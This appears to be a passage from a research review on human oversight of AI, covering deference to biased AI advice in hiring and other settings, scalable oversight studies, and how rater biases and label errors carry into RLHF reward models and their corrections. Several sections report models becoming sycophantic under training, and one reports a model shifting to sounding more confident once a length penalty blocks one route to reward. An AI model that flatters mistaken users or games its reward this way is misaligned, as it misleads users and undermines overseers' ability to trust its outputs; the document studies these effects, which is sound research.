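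The strength of deference can be expressed as a fraction:

pass-through = difference in people's choices / difference in the advice

In the middle row, the share of the difference that passes through is (80 − 20) / (100 − 0), or 60%. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees either aggressive or conservative AI advice after they had chosen a portfolio. About 37% of the difference in advice passed through to their revised portfolios. Most people neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the advice, and the typical person who made changes moved about halfway to the advised portfolio.

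Another approach is to ask for the person's own answer first, then count how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes this as a way to isolate automation bias from other errors. However, *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the advice as one of the things that reduce over-reliance, so asking for an answer first may reduce the bias being measured.

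### Matched CVs and biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) varied the AI advice given to 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five men's CVs, then had four minutes to choose three men to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations indicated race. Other people had rated these four men's work histories as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

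Participants completed one scenario without advice, then three with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three real language models favored White candidates, then used either those rates or the same rates with the groups swapped. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half well paid, such as sales engineer, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper.

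The table shows how often participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

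Without advice, people showed no significant racial preference, and the gap between 41% and 54% for low-status jobs could easily be due to chance. With moderate advice, which favoured one group in roughly three-quarters of recommendations, their choices closely matched the AI's rates. With severe advice, they fell slightly short of full agreement. The pass-through was 81% for high-status jobs and 71% for low-status ones. People followed the AI about as readily whichever racial group it favoured.

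The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants had to pick three of four qualified men, so even someone who followed the AI completely would still interview a candidate from the other group. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice in favour of White candidates raised a White candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95%. It lowered the chance for the other candidates, whose CVs were equally good, from about 75% to 55%, which is still a serious disadvantage.

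A more basic objection is that following the AI wasn't a mistake in any single case. The four candidates were about equally good, participants earned $8.65 whatever they chose, and the AI at least gave them a way to break the tie. The experiment therefore probably shows deference near its strongest. But a recruiter with several similar CVs and little time is also tempted to follow the AI, and using a biased program to break many such ties results in discrimination.

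The researchers also tried using an implicit association test, which employers already use in bias training. In this test, people sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and their speed indicates how readily they associate, say, White people with high status. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first showed about 13% more preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs. In the comparisons with Asian candidates, they showed a similar drop in preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs.

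This evidence is thin. The order of the tasks changed the overall relationship between job status and race (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from a reminder about stereotypes. The analysis also gave no sign that the test changed how closely people followed the AI, which was the main source of the bias.

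### Professionals who made little use of the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much weaker deference among hiring and lending professionals. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who served as applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

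The researchers trained two versions of an AI to predict each applicant's performance. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

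Reviewers who worked without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, reviewers discriminated against women and Italians. Reviewers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, even though the researchers had told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

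Reviewers didn't follow either version of the AI much. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Because they deferred so little to begin with, a warning could not have reduced their deference much, so the lack of a difference between the two AIs is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion. Most reviewers would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

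Even such weak advice can reverse the gender gap if the original bias is small. If reviewers working alone chose the man in 47% of mixed pairs, advice that raised his chances by 5 percentage points would bring that to 52%. The reviewers would still make most decisions themselves, but they would now discriminate against women instead of men.

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
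|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Members of the public | Human resources and banking professionals |
| Pay | Fixed | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance |
| Applicants | Similar in quality | Differed in education, income, interview score and other traits |
| Information about the AI's bias | None | Reviewers knew whether it used gender and nationality |
| Deference | 71–81% pass-through from severe advice | AI's favourite chosen about 55% of the time at a two-step gap |

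The measures in the last row aren't identical, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The difference in the applicants probably matters most. A reviewer choosing between two similar CVs has little to go on except the AI's advice, whereas one comparing people with different education and interview scores can find their own reasons. Pay is a less likely explanation, because it rewarded the professionals for following the AI.

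Professional experience doesn't reliably stop people from following a wrong AI either. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Judges also vary in how often they follow AI tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a trial of a risk-assessment tool in which judges followed it 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode such tools.

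### Recruiters who improved on the AI's list

The best evidence that review can reduce bias comes from ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. The site showed recruiters 100 candidates recommended by an AI for each vacancy. They could look through the list and then search the database, or skip the list and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured the balance between the sexes with a ratio:

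parity ratio = share of women in the database contacted / share of men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of hearing from a recruiter.

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list (as many as the recruiter contacted) | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – from the AI's list | 0.791 |
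| – from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of" their parts, because recruiters who used the list had a better ratio than those who didn't. But vacancies weren't randomly assigned, and recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked.

Recruiters' choice of when to use the AI's list seems to matter, because the lists they used were already more balanced than the ones they skipped. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used it. Since the average across all vacancies was 0.699, the ratio where they skipped it must have been about 0.68. The same calculation for all 100 recommendations gives about 0.66 where recruiters used the list and 0.61 where they skipped it. These gaps of 0.03 to 0.05 are about as large as the 0.041 advantage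 credited to the combination.

The improvement on the AI's list is more convincing because the comparison is between candidates for the same vacancies. The ratio was 0.650 among the recommended candidates whom recruiters viewed and 0.791 among those they contacted. Among viewed candidates, women were therefore about 22% more likely than men to be contacted (0.791 / 0.650 = 1.22).

It isn't clear why. The site hid names, photographs and gender, so recruiters couldn't look for women directly, though a CV can give other clues. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned a bias from earlier recruiters, who could see names and photographs. The recruiters reviewing its lists may then have recognised good candidates it had ranked too low. They don't seem to have chosen weaker candidates for the sake of balance, because contacted candidates were no less likely to respond positively when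 the ratio was higher.

A ratio below 1 can occur without unfairness, because the ratio compares everyone in the database regardless of occupation. If most vacancies are for electricians and most electricians are men, a fair recruiter will contact more men.

### When it takes effort to disagree

Hiring decisions rarely have a correct answer to check reviewers against. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task that has one, reading greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Each of 2,784 online workers saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors.

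The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. The first three suggestions were correct for half of the workers and wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The scores came from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Neither the opening suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect. Having to supply the right figure made people reject fewer suggestions, and so miss more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites this as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting it takes extra effort. But the workers who had to supply the figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A regression with further controls showed no difference in accuracy.

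*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory that keep these things apart:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Applied to a reviewer who checks an AI, H is the share of wrong suggestions they reject and F is the share of correct suggestions they reject. Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first measure, d′, is the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong, and c is their reluctance to object. Suppose that one reviewer is quick to object and another is slow:

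| | Quick to object | Slow to object |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 80% | 70% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Ability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Reluctance (c) | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy if 4 in 7 suggestions are wrong | 76% | 74% |
| Accuracy if 1 in 10 suggestions is wrong | 71% | 79% |

The two reviewers are equally able. When errors are rare, the slow reviewer is more accurate but lets through 50% more errors than the other. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer whose main job is to catch rare, serious mistakes.

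Workers' attitudes mattered more than the incentives. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI less missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

The type of error mattered most. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether automation bias caused the 31% rate. Workers who didn't understand the rules might have written down the same wrong figure without the AI's suggestion.

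### When the AI knows more than the reviewer

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI models that know more than they do. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for longer. People may have succeeded by answering whatever they already knew and copying the model on everything else. That strategy catches some errors, but only when the person knows something the model doesn't.

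Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four such questions, discussed them with an older OpenAI model and then answered again. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of the four questions.

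The discussion raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer. Each of the 192 people faced one question on which that answer was wrong, and 72 (38%) got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the person noticed a contradiction in the model's answers or got other useful information from the conversation. This scepticism also led people to answer incorrectly on about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly.

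Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and they did better when that answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory, and their higher overall accuracy (73% versus 69%) could be due to chance.

In the second study, the researchers gave people more time and much better pay. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each at $17.50 a question, and later participants also earned $15 for each correct answer. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than the AI.

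After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has read a plausible answer may search for support, find a page that confirms a minor claim in it and trust the whole answer more.

Alternatively, the questions that GPT-4 got wrong may have been harder, and a careful person who searched online without seeing its answer might have made the same mistake. Everyone saw the same AI answers, so the study can't separate these explanations. If half of the participants had seen an argument for the opposite answer, comparing the two groups' confidence after research would have shown whether the AI had influenced the search.

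### Whose failure is it?

The clearest case of reviewers' own bias is the professionals' preference for applicants of a particular nationality. They showed it without AI and still showed it when a fair AI ignored nationality. In the analysis by Gaudeul and colleagues, reviewers' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none, although the team also says that reviewers followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The simplest reading is that the reviewer's bias and the AI's bias add together, so a fair AI leaves the reviewer's bias in place.

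The racial gaps in the CV experiment came from the advice, because they were absent without it and changed direction when the advice did. The discrimination against women in the Joint Research Centre's study also came from the advice. Reviewers followed the AI in both cases, but they may be just as willing to follow a person. In an experiment described in *Source-Dependent Deference*, Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice did as much harm under either label. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also shows people revising their beliefs similarly after advice labelled as human and as AI. An employer who replaced the software with a biased colleague's shortlist might therefore get similar results.

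Some failures appear only when a person and an AI work together. Wilson and colleagues asked participants how important the recommendations had been to them. Among those who said "not important", severely biased advice that fitted a stereotype, such as favouring White men for well-paid jobs, changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severely biased advice that went against the stereotype changed them by 49 points. These people may have been alert to the familiar kind of bias and missed the unfamiliar kind. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, but testing the AI or the reviewer alone could not reveal this kind of selective deference.

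Shared advice can also make reviewers more alike. In the second oversight study, scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers, and 6 points among those who also had its list of questions. A separate group of ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their standard deviation was 12 points. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held the best reviewers back. But if people who have read the same answer tend to make the same mistakes, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's advice is a much better check on the first than one who has.

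## How far do rater errors carry into models, and what corrects them?

A reviewer's mistake affects the case in front of them, but a rater's mistake can affect every answer that a model later gives. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in scores that fits this preference is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

so the reward model adds 0.405 to an answer's score for being the longer of the two. Now take a shorter answer that is truly better by 0.3, which means that raters without the bias would choose it 57% of the time. With the bias, it wins only σ(0.3 − 0.405) = 47% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the worse answer first. More labels don't help, because they only make the estimate of 0.405 more precise.

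Treating the bias as a fixed bonus is a simplification, because a rater who notices that the long answer omits the legal deadline may stop caring about its length.

### How training enlarges a small preference

The last step of RLHF can turn a narrow preference into a habit. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward score, and β is the strength of training, which is higher when developers let the model move further from its starting point. If the model begins by giving the two answers above equally often, the longer and worse one ends up with these shares:

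| Strength of training (β) | Raters without the bias | Raters with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 53% |
| 5 | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 89% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same theory to work out when training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. For any one question,

change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

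where p is how often the model agreed before training. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ among agreeing answers, m₀ among answers that correct the user, and Z among all answers. Agreement therefore rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. How far it rises depends on the starting point. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed half of the time will agree 67% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time.

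When training is weak, the direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. That average comes from the log-odds of raters' choices, so a simple majority of comparisons doesn't settle it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair its error is so bad that they reject it 99% of the time. The average is

0.9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.09

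and weak training makes the model slightly less sycophantic, although raters chose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons overall. Strong training can reverse this, because e^(βr) gives great weight to a few agreeing answers with very high scores.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N. As the number of responses increased, the selected ones became more sycophantic on the questions where the reward models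 had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

That fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that the preference for agreement comes from raters. A reward model may also score a wrong answer highly because the model lacks the relevant fact. The researchers suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but it is consistent with how strongly Chatbot Arena's users prefer answers that agree with their own invalid moral claims.

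Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on their rewritten pairs. The models chose the longer version 60% of the time, and people chose it 34% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model favoured features that people mildly disliked. It may have exaggerated weak patterns in its training labels, where answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the relevant comparisons.

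They also report that the models contradicted the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of pairs, which they call miscalibration. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because when people split evenly on flattery and rarely agree, even a model with exactly the right overall preference will contradict many of the majorities.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

Wu measured the effect of random errors by reversing labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used to study sycophancy. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels. One model, DeBERTa, had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other, Gemma, had 2 billion.

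The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at a label error rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen response scored higher, by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

Random label errors can halve the fitted gap between two responses without changing which one scores higher. If raters prefer response A 95% of the time, the fitted gap is about 3. Reversing 16.3% of those labels at random leaves 80% favouring A and reduces the gap to 1.4. A developer could offset the smaller scores by training more strongly. Changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of its training labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked the responses differently from the version trained on clean labels in 11% of test comparisons, and with 30% reversed it did so in 20%.

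Random errors also seem to have made the reward model more dependent on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Wu suggests that the model relies more on surface features as the real signal weakens. If that happens generally, careless labelling can give a model a length bias even when the raters have none.

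Errors on close calls affected the model most. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the reward model's scores were closest, DeBERTa's preferences changed on 40% of test comparisons. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps changed only 23%. People are probably most error-prone on close calls, but they would make fewer errors than Wu introduced. A rater with no idea which answer is better will pick the wrong one about half the time, whereas Wu made all of those labels wrong.

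Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Reversing half of the labels at random left no information in them, so the selected responses were no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, because the procedure always keeps the highest score. A developer who watches only those scores will see steady improvement whether or not the responses get better.

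People in Wu's choice-blindness study agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, so the dataset was already noisy. The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% are for errors added to that noise, and a developer can't use them to work out how many errors are safe.

### Changing what raters see

The simplest correction is to hide information that shouldn't affect a rater's judgment. The authorship label that moved readers' choices by 13.7 points in Haverals and Martin's experiment can't affect raters who never see it. Hiding the label has almost no downside in ordinary preference labelling. In content moderation, though, hiding details about an author can remove context the reviewer needs, such as whether someone who used a slur belongs to the group it targets. Developers also can't hide an answer's length from raters who have to read it.

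Randomising the order of responses leaves the rater's bias in place but stops it from favouring one model. Suppose raters would choose a response 70% of the time if position didn't matter, and that appearing on the right adds 0.405 to a response's score. They will choose it 78% of the time on the right and 61% on the left. If software picks the side at random, the average is 69%, so the bias does very little harm. If one developer's model always appears on the left, its rate falls by nine percentage points.

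Asking raters whether position affects them is no substitute for testing them. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

### Removing or reweighting raters

There is little evidence that dropping unreliable raters improves reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which examines inconsistent harm ratings, shows that filtering or reweighting raters changes the labels, but leaves open whether it produces a better reward model. Either method also changes whose standards count, because the more consistent raters in the paper's data were considerably more severe.

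A gentler method keeps everybody and estimates how much to trust each person:

P(rater picks A) = σ(k × [r(A) − r(B)])

A careful rater has a high k, and one who answers at random has a k of zero, so their labels don't affect the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models of this kind could account for much of the inconsistency, but they object that a single number can't show whether a rater has no preference or has misread the question and needs clearer instructions.

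Neither approach removes a shared bias. If all the raters lean towards long answers, there is nobody to drop, and the formula above has no term for length. Weighting raters by how often they agree with their colleagues, as Dawid and Skene's method in effect does, doesn't help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the same would apply to a bias caused by shared working conditions.

### Subtracting the bias

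A developer who knows that length adds a bonus of 0.405 to the longer answer's score can subtract it, but the bonus is hard to estimate correctly. Many methods estimate it from ordinary labels, where longer answers often contain more useful information, so they also subtract some of the value of that information. A paired test with padded answers avoids this problem but needs to be fairly large. If raters pick the longer version in 60% of 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

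Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a mistaken user:

penalty = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

If agreeing answers have no advantage, the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from increasing agreement. Using it requires a program that can detect when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. A model under training may also find ways of agreeing that the program misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. The researchers didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

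### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the training data instead of the scores. They looked for comparisons where neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, then put the new pair into the training data with the original winner still preferred. In the deposit example, the short answer with the legal deadline would be preferred over a version of the bad answer full of legal Latin. They also added ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new pairs didn't make the training data too unusual.

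Further training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The average hides a mixed result:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two failures occurred because the correction pushed the reward models too far. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers somewhat less often, before they were trained on examples in which these features always lose. Developers should therefore compare a model's bias with human judgements before they try to remove it.

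The rejected response in these examples was already worse, so the label doesn't show that jargon itself is neutral or bad. For a feature that should make no difference, such as padding, developers could also pair an answer with and without it and record a tie, which can count as half a win for each version in the Bradley–Terry model. That would train the reward model to ignore the feature.

### Repairing biased hiring labels

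Audit studies can correct biased decisions as well as expose them. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used one to correct employers' decisions before training an algorithm on them. Their data came from an experiment that sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and otherwise comparable. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the two older groups.

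Because the CVs were comparable by design, the callback rates should have been equal, so the researchers can calculate how many labels to change. In the full dataset, changing about 408 young applicants' callbacks to rejections and 408 older applicants' rejections to callbacks would equalise the rates. This would change only 2% of the labels.

The researchers didn't know which labels to change, so they trained a model to predict callbacks and used it to estimate each applicant's chances at both ages, with everything else on the CV the same. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much youth helped that applicant. They then changed the labels that age seemed most likely to have decided.

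The usual alternative is to delete some of the rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. The researchers compared the two methods by looking at applicants whose correct label was "no callback" and calculating how much more often the algorithm would call the young ones than the older ones:

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in favour of the young |
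|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

An employer who tested the second algorithm on the original labels would conclude that it slightly favoured older people. When tested on the repaired labels, it favoured younger people about as much as before. The gap was larger with a neural network, at 9.5 points. Training on repaired labels reduced the gap to 1.7 points and lowered AUC, a measure of how well the algorithm ranks applicants (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), by about one point.

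The comparison favours the repair method, because the same method produced the labels for the final test, and nobody knows which applicants a fair employer would have called. The algorithm was also a poor predictor, with an AUC of around 58 before any correction. Under the printed instructions, the labels repaired are those of the older applicants whom being younger would have helped least, but the explanation beside them implies repairing the labels of those it would have helped most.

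A developer could apply the same idea to preference labels. If raters favour padded answers in a paired test, the auditor knows how many labels are wrong, because the two versions should have won equally often. The developer would again need a model of the bias to decide which labels to change in the ordinary data.

### Checking a random sample carefully

The other statistical repair corrects the totals without changing individual labels. Suppose raters call 30% of 1,000 chatbot responses harmful, and a developer sends a random 200 of the 1,000 to an expert panel. The raters had called 33% of those 200 harmful, but the panel calls only 27% harmful. Subtracting this six-point difference from the raters' 30% gives an estimate of 24% for the full set. This is a better estimate than the panel's 27% alone, because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged responses than the full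 set.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend this to three layers. A program scores every item, people label a random sample, and an adjudicator decides a random part of that sample. The corrected label for each item is

g + (R / π)(h − g) + (RV / πρ)(a − h)

g is the prediction from the program's score and other known facts about the item, h is a better prediction that also uses the human labels, and a is the adjudicator's verdict. R is 1 if people labelled the item, V is 1 if the adjudicator decided it, and both are otherwise 0. π and ρ are the chances of selection for labelling and for adjudication. An unchecked item keeps the program's prediction, and the checked items are used to correct the average error of the rest.

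The selection needn't give every item the same chance. A developer might adjudicate half of the responses on which raters disagree and a tenth of those on which they agree, then count each adjudicated disagreement twice and each adjudicated agreement ten times. Checking some agreements is essential because it is the only way to catch errors that the raters share. Many developers send only disagreements to an expert, and no formula can recover the shared errors this misses.

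In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the method's typical error was 10–17% smaller than that of an estimate from adjudicated labels alone. A developer using only adjudicated labels would need roughly 23–45% more of them to get the same improvement. The method assumes that the adjudicator is right, or at least that the developer wants to know what the adjudicator would have said. If adjudicators also prefer long answers, the method will reproduce that bias.

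Chew and Williams designed the method for statistics such as averages and regressions. In principle it should also work for training a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry loss is linear in the label, so errors that average out in the labels also average out in the loss. But it might be very noisy in practice. If people label 10% of comparisons and an adjudicator decides a quarter of those, each of the adjudicator's corrections counts 40 times.

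### When removing one bias brings out another

To test what happens after a correction, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on long answers. The penalty subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text). They compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
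|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They argue that length and confidence are linked, and that a model that can no longer earn reward by writing more will earn it by sounding more certain. For example, a warning such as "check this with a lawyer" adds length, so the penalty encourages the model to drop it.

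The experiment shows the loss of accuracy more clearly than the substitution. Confidence rose by only four points, and shorter answers may have been less accurate because the model had less space to reason. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change measurably. The experiment used one small model and a fixed penalty rather than one estimated from data.

A developer who tests only the reward model could easily miss the damage. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. It reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a standard set of answers. But among answers to the same question, the four leading reward models they tried favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. When they used the adjusted scores to choose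 the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, which differ only in the language model being trained. In one case, the correction works cleanly. In a second, it improves the answers but shifts another bias. In a third, it swaps one bias for another without improving anything, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and makes the answers worse.

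The researchers advise developers to examine what the model writes after training, or after best-of-N selection, using at least two different starting models. They also recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, whichever bias the developers set out to remove. Even all these checks together cover only the biases on the list. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed came with evidence from every check. Five had made answers worse in at least one setting, and 12 had improved the trained model's answers but hadn't been tested for enough other biases.

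### Would model judges do better?

If human raters cause so much trouble, developers could replace them with a language model, and many already do. The available comparisons give little reason to think that this removes the biases:

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a human or AI authorship label | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Chose the flattering version | About 50% | About 75–85% |
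| Accepted a choice they hadn't made | 91% | At most 1.5% for nine models, 4–33% for six |
| Gave up their choice under pressure | Not tested | 91.4% (median) |

Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same literary passages they gave human readers. The models chose GPT-4's versions 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels, and 64.1% with reversed labels. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the prejudice from human culture, partly through preference labels. The experiment can't separate the effect of preference labels from that of the rest of the training data.

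The figures for flattery come from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Reward models were closer to people on flattery, so not every automated rater shows the excess. All three judges are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so a developer would have to repeat the test on a current model.

Models did far better than people on choice blindness, but they had an easier task. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, while their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. The human participants saw only the wrong response and had to rely on memory. When Wu removed the models' reasons and left only their choice, four of the 15 did significantly worse, and DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false choice rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

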